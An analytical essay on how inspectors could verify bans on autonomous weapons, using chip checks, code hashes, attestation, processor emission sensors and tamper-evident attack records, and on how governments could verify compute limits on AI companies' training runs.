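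He called the method blunt and proposed using it as a first pass before a closer inspection. It depends on AI in weapons needing special chips. He cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that within five years 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be of a type made only for AI, and concluded that inspectors would soon be able to recognise most AI systems in machines by their chips.

Those five years ended in February 2026. Even if the estimate was right about the market, it was a poor guide to inspecting weapons, because inspectors need to know whether a weapon can attack autonomously without an AI chip and how often permitted weapons contain one.

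Many weapons can work without an AI chip. The Phalanx, a ship's gun with an automatic mode, entered service in 1980, long before anyone sold AI chips. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, says that a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Neural networks don't always need special chips either. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that running a trained model generally takes much less computing than training it. Mittelsteadt himself accepts that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone, though he suggests that a slow system might not be much of a threat. That is less reassuring given the war in Ukraine, where, according to Kallenborn, Ukraine and Russia have both fielded more than a million drones, many of them small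 and cheap.

AI chips have also become common in machines that are not autonomous weapons. Some phone processors have had built-in circuits for neural networks since 2017, so an inspector may not find a separate AI chip. A remotely piloted drone may use an AI chip to process its video or to guide a missile in the last seconds of flight.

Kallenborn nevertheless thinks that the absence of an AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities, although the presence of one would prove little. The strength of that evidence depends on how many autonomous weapons lack a chip. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a drone has a forbidden autonomous mode, and that 60 per cent of permitted drones contain an AI chip. If 95 per cent of forbidden drones also had one, finding no chip would lower the inspectors' estimate to about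 1.4 per cent. If only 70 per cent did, the estimate would fall to about 7.7 per cent. What Kallenborn says about paintball turrets suggests that the second case is closer to the truth for simple weapons.

### Limits on size, weight and payload

States could avoid inspecting software by limiting something that inspectors can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules on size, weight, power, endurance or payload, even where the worry is what AI lets a weapon do. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person flies. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check.

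Inspectors could check compliance with such a rule using a tape measure and scales, and a software update can't change a drone's weight. But the rule also forbids weapons that nobody objects to, and the war in Ukraine has probably made many armies unwilling to accept that for small drones. A soldier can also turn a small civilian drone into a weapon by attaching a grenade, so inspectors looking at drones in a warehouse may not be able to tell which ones will be armed.

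The idea looks more promising for large systems that few states have yet built, such as armed uncrewed ships. Altmann also suggests that states exchange information on their remotely controlled weapons, including the weapons' size. That would give inspectors a baseline for checking physical limits.

Lamberth and Scharre also consider rules about behaviour that other states can observe, such as how an autonomous ship should act near other vessels. The ship's owner could use any software as long as the ship followed the rule. But they concede that a software update could quickly change the ship's behaviour, a problem that also affects every inspection of software.

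### A thousand drones and one update

Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and has secretly altered 50 of them so that they can attack without an order. Inspectors choose 60 at random and can recognise an altered drone when they examine one. The chance that all 60 are unaltered is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (891/941) ≈ 0.04.

The inspectors therefore have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone. If the state had altered only five, the chance would be about 27 per cent.

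For missiles, which take months to rebuild, such a result would remain useful for some time. But if the inspectors leave on Monday evening, the owner can send an update on Tuesday that alters all 1,000 drones. The inspectors' calculation was correct, but it applied only to Monday. Even if they had inspected all 1,000 and been certain to find any altered drone, they could not have ruled out an update on Tuesday.

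More frequent visits help if they are unannounced. Suppose the owner runs the forbidden version on 30 days a year and inspectors make four unannounced visits on random days. They would have about a 29 per cent chance of arriving on at least one of those 30 days. If the owner had a day's notice, it could restore the approved version, and the chance would be close to zero.

### Comparing hashes

Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors keep a cryptographic hash of the approved code so they can detect changes between visits. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the entire Book of Genesis into 64 characters, and nobody can work backwards from them to the text.

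After the first inspection, the inspectors would hash the code and take away only the hash, so the owner's code would never leave the base. At the next visit they would hash the installed code again and compare the two hashes. A match would show that the drone contained the approved version at both visits. But it would show only that the code was the same, so later comparisons would not reveal an error in the first inspection.

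Mittelsteadt considers the risk that someone could break the hash function and alter the code without changing its hash. He thinks this is extremely unlikely for the best functions, and notes that Bitcoin's use of hashing gives hackers a large financial reason to try. But older functions have failed. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, which was once standard. Negotiators would need to choose a current function and agree on how to replace it.

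Routine, legitimate updates also make hashes harder to use for inspection. Armies update software to correct faults, support new equipment and respond to enemy jamming, and each update changes the hash. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu changes it as much as installing an autonomous mode does. If a drone's software changed every two weeks, inspectors would have to approve 26 versions a year or accept that most mismatches did not indicate a violation.

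Verification zones make this much easier. Mittelsteadt notes that inspectors can hash a single zone instead of the whole system. The owner could then update navigation and target recognition freely, and inspectors would need a new hash only when the firing software changed. A checkpoint that does little more than test signatures should rarely need to change.

Hash checks work less well for software that continues to learn in service. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* says that weapons reviews have generally dealt with fairly static software whose behaviour stayed fixed once the weapon was in service. A model that adjusts its own parameters has a new hash after each adjustment. Under the zone scheme, it would have to stay in a closed part, where its hash wouldn't matter.

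Inspectors also could not rely on the drone's main computer to calculate the hash, because altered software could return the value they expect. They would have to read the memory with equipment they trust, which is practical during a visit but not between visits.

### Asking a drone what it is running

Mittelsteadt imagines a "hashing device" fitted to the drone, which would occasionally hash the code and broadcast the result. Computer engineers call a dependable version of this "attestation", and many ordinary computers can already do it. A small security chip, separate from the main processor, holds a secret signing key. When the computer starts, each program hashes the next, and the chip stores the results. An outside party then sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the stored hashes and sends them back. The random number shows that the answer is not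 a recording of an old one.

With attestation, inspectors could check remotely which software version a drone had started. If every drone sent an attestation once a day, inspectors would detect an update to the whole fleet within a day. That would largely solve the problem that software inspected on Monday can be replaced on Tuesday.

But the usual design assumes the computer's owner is honest and wants protection from intruders. In arms control, the owner is the party under suspicion and can keep the chip in a workshop for as long as it likes. In 2010 the American engineer Christopher Tarnovsky showed that he could open a widely used security chip and extract its secrets. A state's laboratories could presumably do at least as well. Each government would also distrust a chip the other had made, so the two would probably have to design it together and seal it in place.

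Even a secure chip records only which software the computer started, and a fault in that software might let someone change its behaviour afterwards. The chip also does not detect a second computer that the owner has added to the drone, so inspectors would still need to open the drone periodically and check that the wiring matched the approved layout.

A military drone can't always answer, either. A radio signal may give away its position, so armies often order radio silence. Inspectors would have to decide whether a drone that had stopped responding was broken, hidden, destroyed or in breach. The owner could store the signed answers and release them later, but that would delay any warning of a breach.

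Continuous monitoring might also raise an alarm at a dangerous time. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of a state that updates its software just before a conflict to improve its performance. Other governments would receive an alert and might conclude that the state was breaking the agreement. The update might be legitimate, but inspectors would have little time to find out.

### Listening to the processor

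The last of Mittelsteadt's methods uses a sensor next to the processor. The current a processor draws varies with the instructions it carries out, and the changing current gives off weak electromagnetic waves. The sensor would first learn the patterns that the approved software produces, then report any that didn't match, without needing to read the code. He says that a nearly identical method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time, and that it could detect breaches "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt".

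This figure comes from an experiment in *IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019). *IDEA* recorded the emissions of a clean device and divided the signal into a dictionary of very short pieces, each covering about 250 processor cycles. To check another run, the program replaced each piece of the new signal with the closest dictionary entry and measured the difference. It raised an alarm if the average difference over a short stretch was too large.

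In the main test, Khan and colleagues placed an antenna one to three metres from a circuit board and recorded 2,009 runs of three small programs on it. They infected 424 of the runs, mostly with ransomware or code that floods a network with traffic. They modified the program itself in only 22 runs, which is the case most like a secret change to a weapon.

The paper's headline result of more than 99.5 per cent is the chance that a randomly chosen infected run looks more unusual than a randomly chosen clean one, which is different from a detection rate. Khan and colleagues also claim in the abstract to detect 100 per cent of modifications with less than 1 per cent false alarms. But for one of the three programs, they had to accept a false alarm rate of up to 12 per cent to catch every modification.

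In a second test they attacked a syringe pump, a temperature controller for a soldering iron and a robotic arm, all built on the Arduino, a simple and popular hobby computer. The method caught all 75 infected runs and raised no false alarms in 75 clean ones. By the rule of three, those results are compatible with miss and false alarm rates of up to about 4 per cent each.

Small error rates matter when a sensor is always on. If 1,000 drones each flew once a day and 1 per cent of flights set off a false alarm, inspectors would receive about ten false alarms a day. If one flight in 1,000 used altered software and the sensor always detected it, only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. Mittelsteadt replies that an uncertain alarm can still prompt a closer look. That's reasonable for a few alarms a month, but probably not for ten a day.

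There are several reasons to doubt that the results would carry over to a military drone. The Arduino has one slow processor that runs one small program. When Khan and colleagues tried a board that ran the Linux operating system, an intrusion had to be about four times as long to be detected reliably, because the operating system's own activity made clean runs more varied. They say the method needs very thorough training, which is hard to achieve for larger programs. A program with 20 nested yes-or-no choices can take more than a million paths. Khan and colleagues leave processors with several cores to future research.

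Noise is another problem. When Khan and colleagues added moderate artificial noise to the signal, their score fell from above 99 per cent to about 95. With stronger noise it fell to 67, when guessing would score 50. A drone's motors, radios and perhaps radar can interfere with the signal, as can other sources it flies past. Mittelsteadt adds that a chip's emissions change as the chip ages.

The method also detects only code that is running. An autonomous mode that the owner keeps switched off gives off no signal, so inspectors couldn't use the sensor to enforce a ban on possessing one. Changes to a neural network may be hard to detect even while it is running. Two versions of a network can carry out almost the same instructions with different numbers, and probably produce similar emissions, even if one selects targets that the other would ignore. A method that recognised an added block of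 malware might not notice that difference.

The owner would also object to the risk of leaks. Khan and colleagues point out that attackers have long used such emissions to steal secrets, including encryption keys. A sensor good enough to recognise small changes in the software might reveal much of what the owner wanted to protect, and armies often shield their equipment to prevent this kind of leak.

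### Making a change take longer

Altmann's conclusion that advance confirmation is "virtually impossible" still holds if confirmation means showing that a drone could never attack without an order. Verification zones limit what inspectors need to see, but the owner can rebuild the drone after they leave. Hashes and attestation can reveal a change but not prevent it. In a war, the inspectors would almost certainly have left, and a government that had decided to break the agreement might not care that a sensor reported the violation.

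Mittelsteadt sets a lower standard, which he takes from the American arms control negotiator Paul Nitze. Verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant breach early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Meeting that standard depends on how long a change takes to become militarily significant, which may be a single night for a fleet that accepts updates by radio.

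Designers could make the checkpoint take longer to remove by building it into hardware. Lamberth and Scharre suggest doing this with code that should never change, for example by storing it in memory that the drone can read but not rewrite. Storing all of a drone's software this way would be impractical, because the owner could never correct a fault. The checkpoint is much better suited to it, since it is short and should rarely change. To remove it, technicians would have to open every drone and replace a part.

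If each replacement took two hours, 25 technicians working 40 hours a week would need two weeks to alter 1,000 drones. Inspectors who arrived unannounced during those two weeks could find broken seals and drones with the wrong part. Inspectors would regain some of the protection they had with physical weapons, though a determined state could employ more technicians or build new drones somewhere else.

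On those terms, the proposal can support the useful claim that, on the day of the visit, no closed part of the inspected drones could fire a weapon without an order from the approved console, and that changing this across the fleet would take long enough to give other states a chance of noticing. The claim holds only for drones built with separate zones, and nobody appears to have tested the whole arrangement on a real weapon. Evidence that a person ordered a particular strike would have to come from records made when it happened.

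## Checking after an attack that a human ordered it

According to Altmann, armed forces routinely record the attacks they carry out by remote control. Outsiders could learn a lot from these recordings about who ordered an attack, but the armed forces keep them and could edit them before showing them. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way for armed forces to keep their recordings secret during a war without being able to change them unnoticed. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024.

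The scheme is for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely controlled ones. Nobody could confirm that a weapon's software had no autonomous option, so Gubrud and Altmann expressed the ban as a requirement that is easier to verify. Whenever an uncrewed weapon uses force, an accountable person must choose the target and order the attack. That person must be "in the loop", giving the order, and not just "on the loop", supervising a machine that would attack without one.

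### Black boxes and glass boxes

The operator's console and the weapon each have a black box that stores full records. The one at the console stores the video and other data shown to the operator, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The codes could be on physical keys that the two people have to guard and that the weapon needs to work. The recording begins just before the operator selects a target and ends shortly after the order to attack. The black box on the weapon records events such as a missile launch, with their times. The state keeps both sets of records.

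Each black box has a "glass box" beside it, so called because anyone may examine the design of its hardware and software. The glass box stores much less than the black box. The one at the console computes a cryptographic hash of the recording and saves it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time together a use-of-force identifier.

Immediately after the attack, the console's glass box sends its identifier by radio to the glass box on the weapon. The weapon's box has also detected the launch or shot and stored the time and a hash of the weapon's data. If the identifier arrives, the weapon holds evidence that it was in contact with a particular console.

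States would register all their remotely operated weapons with a treaty organisation, whose inspectors would visit periodically to check the glass boxes and download the codes. Altmann would also let the organisation read the codes remotely from a national server. Once a recording no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation would ask for the original, compute its hash and compare it with the stored one. Altmann expects this delay to last months, probably not much longer than a year. In 2013 he proposed requesting recordings only when evidence supported a suspicion, but by 2024 he had added random selection.

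### One attack and three faulty records

Suppose that a drone fires a missile at a military lorry and flies home. The times are invented.

| Time | Event | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:30 | The lorry appears on the operator's screen | Console's black box |
| 14:05:48 | The operator selects the lorry | Console's black box |
| 14:06:03 | The operator orders the launch | Console's black box and glass box |
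| 14:06:04 | The missile leaves the drone | Drone's black box and glass box |
| 14:06:08 | The drone receives the console's identifier | Drone's glass box |

Inspectors download the codes three weeks later. After eight months the organisation asks for the recording, and its hash matches. The order came one second before the launch, so the order could have caused the launch, and the drone was in contact with the console four seconds after the launch. The organisation can now watch the video and see that the lorry was on screen for 33 seconds before the order.

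Now suppose someone edited the video in the meantime to remove a bus driving past the lorry. The edited file has a different hash, so the organisation knows it is not the file the console recorded. But the organisation does not know what changed, who changed it or whether a person ordered the attack. A damaged disk, or saving a copy in another video format, would also change the hash, so the organisation should give the state a chance to find the original before drawing conclusions.

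If the console's time stamp were 14:06:09 and the drone still recorded the launch at 14:06:04, the order would appear to have come too late to cause the launch. The drone may have attacked by itself and the operator may have added the order afterwards for the record, or one of the clocks may have been wrong. The organisation could compare other attacks by the same drone that day. A wrong clock would be the likely reason if those attacks also appeared to come about five seconds before their orders, but not if they appeared to come a second after. Clock errors can also hide a breach, because a drone clock that was ten seconds fast would make a launch a few seconds before the order look like a launch after it. Inspectors would therefore have to test the clocks, and the treaty would have to set the largest discrepancy allowed.

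Finally, suppose that the drone's glass box shows a launch at 14:06:04 but no identifier, and that no registered console recorded a matching order. The weapon therefore fired without an order from the safeguarded equipment. An autonomous attack would leave this record, but so would an order from an unregistered console, a faulty glass box or an accidental launch. The enemy may also have sent the order. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer describes sending Russian drones false commands that appear to come from their own operators. Whatever the cause, the state has to explain why it has no record of a human order.

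### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash proves only that the recording has not changed since the glass box stored its hash. A state could let a program choose the targets and issue the orders while the console recorded the real camera picture and an old film of someone's hands, and the glass box would still hash the recording correctly.

Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that the scheme can produce an evidence trail that is hard to forge. A forger would have to make the console's recording agree with the drone's data, the wreckage, satellite photographs and any video that people on the ground posted online. These are good checks on whether the lorry was there, but they provide almost no evidence of who operated the controls.

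A real operator may still do nothing except click "approve". Gubrud and Altmann propose console rules to prevent this. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select a target, at least when the screen showed several, and another to start the attack. The commander would have to hold fire without enough information to tell fighters from civilians "without relying on machine assessment". That standard is much stricter than the one in the December 2025 draft by the group of governmental experts (GGE) on LAWS, which asks states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible".

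With these rules, the recording could show whether the operator had the plain camera picture and how long it was on the screen. If one operator's key approved 40 attacks in ten minutes, the organisation would have good reason to ask how the operator had judged each one. But an army could still comply by having someone press two buttons at a believable speed without considering the attack. The scheme can therefore provide fairly good evidence that a person gave an order, but much weaker evidence that the person thought about it.

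Matching hashes also do not show that the army recorded every attack. Random checks could find recordings that the army had altered, but not an attack by a drone that never had a glass box, because the organisation would have no hash for that attack.

The victims of an attack can report it, but the organisation could not easily look for it among the codes, because an identifier contains a time but no place. An army that made 5,000 attacks a day would produce one identifier every 17 seconds on average, so nearly any unrecorded attack would happen within a minute of a recorded one. The organisation would have to ask the army for the recording of the reported attack and check that it showed the right place.

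### Signs that records are missing

Altmann proposes looking for attacks that people could hardly have controlled. One sign is a reaction that seems too fast for a person. People need about a quarter of a second to react to a flash of light, and longer to recognise a vehicle and decide to attack it. If drones repeatedly fired within a fifth of a second of a hidden launcher coming into view, it would be hard to believe that people had ordered each shot. But an outside observer may not know when the operator first saw the launcher, so a single fast reaction would prove little.

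Slower reactions are ambiguous. Altmann (2019), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, a statement to a subcommittee of the German parliament, calculated that a supersonic missile covers 5 km in about seven seconds. He thought it would be extremely difficult to decide responsibly in that time. A three-second reaction would therefore cast doubt on how much judgement went into the decision, but it would not show that a machine had made it, because a person could press a button within three seconds.

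The number of groups in a swarm attack is another possible sign of whether humans were directing it. If an army had 60 registered consoles and 200 groups of drones attacked at once, each changing course independently, the operators would have to direct more than three groups per console. Kallenborn points out that drones following pre-programmed satellite navigation routes could look similar, and he considers it more informative if the drones adapt to unexpected events. The number of groups one operator can plausibly direct will also rise. Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia, hopes automation will let one person control many systems, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026).

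Investigators can also examine crashed drones. Kallenborn says that a drone with no apparent means of receiving commands would be strong evidence that it operated autonomously, and that recovered flight logs and video may help. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann expected that a state would struggle to hide the development of powerful autonomous weapons, because it would have to test them extensively. They also wanted the treaty to oblige soldiers and citizens to report violations. The testing argument is still reasonable for large weapons and coordinated swarms, but it is less convincing for small drones, since manufacturers now sell some of the necessary parts separately. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes a module called the TFL-1, which fits several types of drone and keeps tracking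 a target after the operator loses contact.

All these signs have innocent explanations. Their main use would be deciding which recordings to request, and they would be most useful for finding attacks that random selection cannot reach.

### Weapons that destroy themselves

A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its glass box. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and equipment there would compute and store both hashes. He accepts that negotiators still have to work out rules for such weapons.

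This change makes the scheme much weaker. In the lorry example, inspectors could compare a drone's records with a console's. With an exploding drone, they have only what the console received. If the drone attacked without an order and sent nothing, no glass box would hold a record of a launch without a matching order, and the inspectors would find nothing wrong.

The register of weapons would partly solve this problem. If an army had registered 10,000 exploding drones, had 4,000 left and had records of 5,200 attacks, inspectors could ask what had happened to the other 800. Many would probably have crashed or been shot down, and the army might not know which, so a gap of 800 would be only weak evidence of unrecorded attacks. A gap of 5,000 would be hard to explain by such losses.

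Altmann says that the scheme would add negligible cost compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. That is probably true of a large drone that flies for years, but less obviously true of an exploding drone that costs a few hundred dollars, especially if inspectors have to check and seal a box in each one.

### When jamming cuts the link

Operators in Ukraine often lose contact with their drones shortly before impact, mainly because Russian jamming interrupts the radio signal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that many drones have a "target lock" for this reason, according to UNIAN and HuffPost. The operator finds a target and marks it for the drone's camera, and software then follows the target and can complete the attack alone. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, can lose its satellite connection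 in a steep dive even without jamming.

Suppose an operator marks a lorry at 14:06:03, the link fails at 14:06:20 and the drone hits something at 14:06:26. The console has a good record of a person choosing the lorry but none of the last six seconds, and the drone's own data is gone. If the software switched to a passing bus, the recording would still show an order to attack a lorry. Investigators would have to learn about the bus from the wreckage or witnesses.

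Whether the attack complied would depend on how the treaty defined control. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued in a statement to the governmental experts that a person should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before". A delay of six seconds between the last human order and the impact seems compatible with that and an hour does not, but armies will want to know the limit. The treaty could set a maximum delay. Inspectors could take the time of the order from the console, but if the link had failed, they would need another source for the time of impact.

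Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, would be harder to classify. Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in lorries and, by its own account, hit 41 aircraft. It said some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had clearly chosen the bases, but if a drone out of contact picked one aircraft from a row, even a complete console recording would not show anyone choosing it.

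Frequent jamming also makes an incomplete record less informative. Suppose the organisation puts the chance that an attack was autonomous at 10 per cent, and that autonomous attacks always leave incomplete records. If only 2 per cent of lawful attacks had incomplete records, finding one would raise the estimate to about 85 per cent. If jamming spoiled the records of 40 per cent of lawful attacks, the estimate would rise only to about 22 per cent. A state that wanted to hide autonomous attacks could blame jamming for the incomplete records and would often be believed.

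Some drones largely avoid the problem because they trail a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam. An incomplete record from one of these drones would be more suspicious, although cables do break. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. That figure covers only one of Ukraine's forces, and the cable's length limits their range. Drones like the Hornet will probably continue to depend on radio links and target locks.

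### Refusal and delay

A government at war might refuse to hand over its recordings, because they could show the enemy how well its sensors work and what its operators look for. Altmann's main reply is that the recordings would be handed over only after a delay. Gubrud and Altmann add that the government could choose which details of an attack to reveal. The organisation would already hold the hashes, so a substitute recording of an embarrassing attack would not match them.

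This reply works best against a government that cooperates in general but refuses a few recordings, since the organisation would know which attacks the government did not want to discuss. It works less well if the government refuses everything, because an honest state fighting for its survival might do that too, and inspectors may be unable to visit bases under bombardment. Russia stopped American inspections under New START during a war in which the United States was not even fighting. Reading the codes remotely would avoid the visits, but the codes would show how many attacks an army made and when. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore a little too confident that a stolen database would reveal no useful intelligence.

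No state currently has to make or share such records, and the experts' December draft contains no duty to do either.

Even with full cooperation, the finding might come a year after the breach, when the victim could already have lost the war. Nitze's standard requires verification to reveal a significant breach early enough to deny the violator any benefit, and the scheme would fail that standard in most wars. Kallenborn defends checks after the fact on the more modest grounds that they could deter the worst uses of autonomous weapons, though not all uses, and strengthen norms of responsible use.

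A delay of a year matters less to a court than to an army, and the recordings identify an operator and a commander, who might fear prosecution more than their government fears a critical report. To guard against a surprise attack by thousands of drones, other states would want some assurance beforehand. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may want to prove to each other that their drones are configured to require a human in the loop. Such a guarantee and the attack records could support each other, because the records would show whether the guarantee had worked in use.

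### No public test so far

No state or laboratory appears to have tested the scheme. Altmann was still calling for tests in 2024. In September 2025 he helped open a conference in Aachen where 60 scholars and practitioners discussed verification. The short account of the conference by Westerich-Fellner (2025), in *Science · Peace · Security ’25*, mentions no trial.

Related ideas are older and somewhat more developed. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), Richard Garwin proposed in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use cryptographic commitments to declare their conventional forces in Europe. Each side would commit to its declaration in coded form, so that any later change could be detected. Other researchers have proposed similar methods for nuclear warheads, and an international partnership on nuclear disarmament has tested inspection tools and procedures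 in exercises. But unlike an AI weapon in combat, a warhead in storage does not have to send reports while an enemy is jamming its communications.

Altmann suggests testing the glass boxes and their communications in simulations, then in hardware trials with the cooperation of states. Much of the software already exists, so a first trial could be held on an ordinary training range. One team would carry out attacks, some of them autonomous, and try to make all the records look as if a person had ordered the attacks. Another team would receive the hashes and later the recordings, and try to tell which attacks a person had actually ordered. Repeating the trial with a jammer on would show how much of the evidence survives.

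Altmann would also like states to start keeping secure records before a treaty exists, as a confidence-building measure. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording was authentic. A government accused of an autonomous attack could then release its recording of the attack, though it would not have to.

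## Verifying what AI companies do

Governments own their missiles, so inspectors under New START dealt mainly with soldiers and officials. With AI, private companies build the most powerful models and run most of the data centres. If the United States and China agreed to limit such models, the companies would not be parties to the agreement. Each government would have to answer to the other for what its companies did, so it would first need to find out what they were doing.

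### The chemical industry as a precedent

Governments accepted this kind of responsibility when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each member must forbid chemical weapons work by any person or company on its territory, back the ban with criminal penalties, and appoint a national authority to deal with the international inspectors.

Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. A plant that makes or uses more than a tonne of it in a year must declare this to its government, which informs the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Above ten tonnes, the organisation can send inspectors at 48 hours' notice to compare the plant with its declaration and check that it is not making banned chemicals. An American company may refuse to let them in, but the US government can then seek a search warrant.

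The company is accountable to its own government under ordinary law, and the government is accountable to the other members. Small users are exempt because they fall below the thresholds. Many proposals for verifying AI development copy both features, but set the thresholds in computing power instead of tonnes.

Some arms control precedents do not carry over to AI. Inspectors at a chemical plant can test a sample, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, points out that a person standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating without special tools. A plant also stays where it is, whereas an AI company can rent chips in another country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists this as a way round checks that depend on where chips are. An agreement would therefore have to bind the countries that host data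 centres as well as those where the companies have their headquarters.

### What a chip count can rule out

The Board considers compute one of the most promising things to verify. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which occupy buildings and draw a lot of power. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to track because anyone who has them can copy them.

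The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run. If each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, then 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips it would take about 29 days.

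Inspectors who want a firm limit should not rely on the 40 per cent figure, because a company might use its chips more efficiently. At full speed, 10,000 chips would need 116 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors know that a company had only those chips for 100 days, they can rule out a run of that size without seeing its code. They need to know which chips the company had, since newer ones are faster, and the rule must specify which operations count, since most AI chips work faster with less precise numbers.

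All this assumes that the company has no other chips. To complete the same run secretly in a year at 40 per cent use, it would need about 7,900 of them. If each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the hidden site would use about 11 megawatts, which would be unremarkable for a factory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for such sites with infrared satellite images, electricity data, customs records and reports of large purchases. It also lists ways to evade each of these, such as putting the data centre underground or inside a power plant. Its energy estimates may be accurate enough to detect only large violations. Counting chips as they leave the factory would probably help more, much as American inspectors once counted missiles at the factory gate in Votkinsk.

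### One training run through four checks

Suppose an agreement requires safety tests before any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A company with 100,000 chips declares that it spent 17.4 days in June on a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the rest of the month answering customers' requests.

Inspectors start with the chip inventory. They visit the data centre, check the serial numbers of a random sample of machines, and find that they match the company's declaration. At 40 per cent use, 100,000 chips could have performed 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, enough for a single run above the limit. With 30,000 chips, the company could not have exceeded the limit even at full speed, and the inspectors would not have needed to check anything else.

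The next check uses signed records of which programs each chip loaded and when, a form of the attestation that Mittelsteadt's scheme would need for drones. The records would show 17.4 days of training and 12.6 days of serving customers. As with the drones, the owner holds the chips and could tamper with them.

Network measurements could provide evidence that does not come from the chips. Training a large model involves constant exchanges of data across the whole cluster, while the data exchanged to answer a customer's request can stay within a group of a few hundred chips. A network tap copies the traffic by splitting the light in a fibre-optic cable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, describes taps that compute hashes of the traffic and send only those to the other government. The company keeps the traffic and computes the hashes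 from its own copy to make sure the tap sends out nothing else.

The last check is recomputation. The other government picks some of the hashes at random, and the company brings the matching data into a closed evaluation area inside its own facility. Each side has a computer there that it trusts. Both computers confirm that the data matches the hashes, have the declared calculation rerun, and compare the results. Nothing leaves the area unless the two computers agree.

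To exceed the limit, the company would have had to secretly perform another 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training, which would take 278 of the month's 720 hours. If inspectors recomputed ten randomly chosen hours, they would have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing all 278. A company that breaks a compute limit has to falsify a large part of its records, so even a small sample is likely to expose it. But using an approved model for a forbidden purpose may take only a few requests among millions, and the draft treats this as the hardest violation to detect.

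The draft follows a single customer's request through the system, and notes that training is harder to tap because the traffic is much heavier. The system is meant to add less than 10 per cent to the cost of the hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent, using parts already on sale. It includes duplicate computers because neither government would trust the other's chips. According to the draft, nuclear specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

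A recomputation could fail because the company lied or because of a hardware fault. The draft's plan involves screening millions of pieces of work a day. With five million checks a day and one innocent mismatch per million, inspectors would have to explain five mismatches every day. A cheating company could also blame hardware faults for mismatches it caused. The draft proposes measuring the normal fault rate beforehand and agreeing on a series of steps, each disclosing more information, that ends in a finding of either error or deceit, but it does not specify the steps.

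### The six approaches of Baker and colleagues

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to verifying large-scale AI development, meaning the use of thousands of chips for several months. Three rely on devices and three on people.

| Approach | What it depends on | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A trustworthy chip design and supply chain | Secure start-up and confidential computing on some chips | Designs vetted by both sides and adopted in leading chips |
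| Network taps | Access to the cables, and analysis that can recognise the work | Taps on ordinary networks | Taps suited to AI clusters, proven analysis, small trusted clusters |
| Sensors such as power meters, with recomputation | Physical security and a good estimate of the power a declared run should use | Basic sensors | Tests for code written to fool recomputation, tamper-proof enclosures |
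| Whistleblower programmes | An insider who knows and is willing to report | Programmes in other fields | Protection for AI staff against their own state |
| Staff interviews | Accomplices who cannot all lie convincingly | Practice in other fields | An agreed right to question AI staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies' own sources | Existing agencies | A way for other countries to check the findings |

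They call the approaches largely independent and argue that each could verify compliance by itself once fully developed. Six independent checks that each missed 30 per cent of violations would together miss fewer than one in a thousand. But some failures would affect several checks at once. A secret data centre would have no taps or sensors, and a state that picked its most loyal engineers to run it could weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

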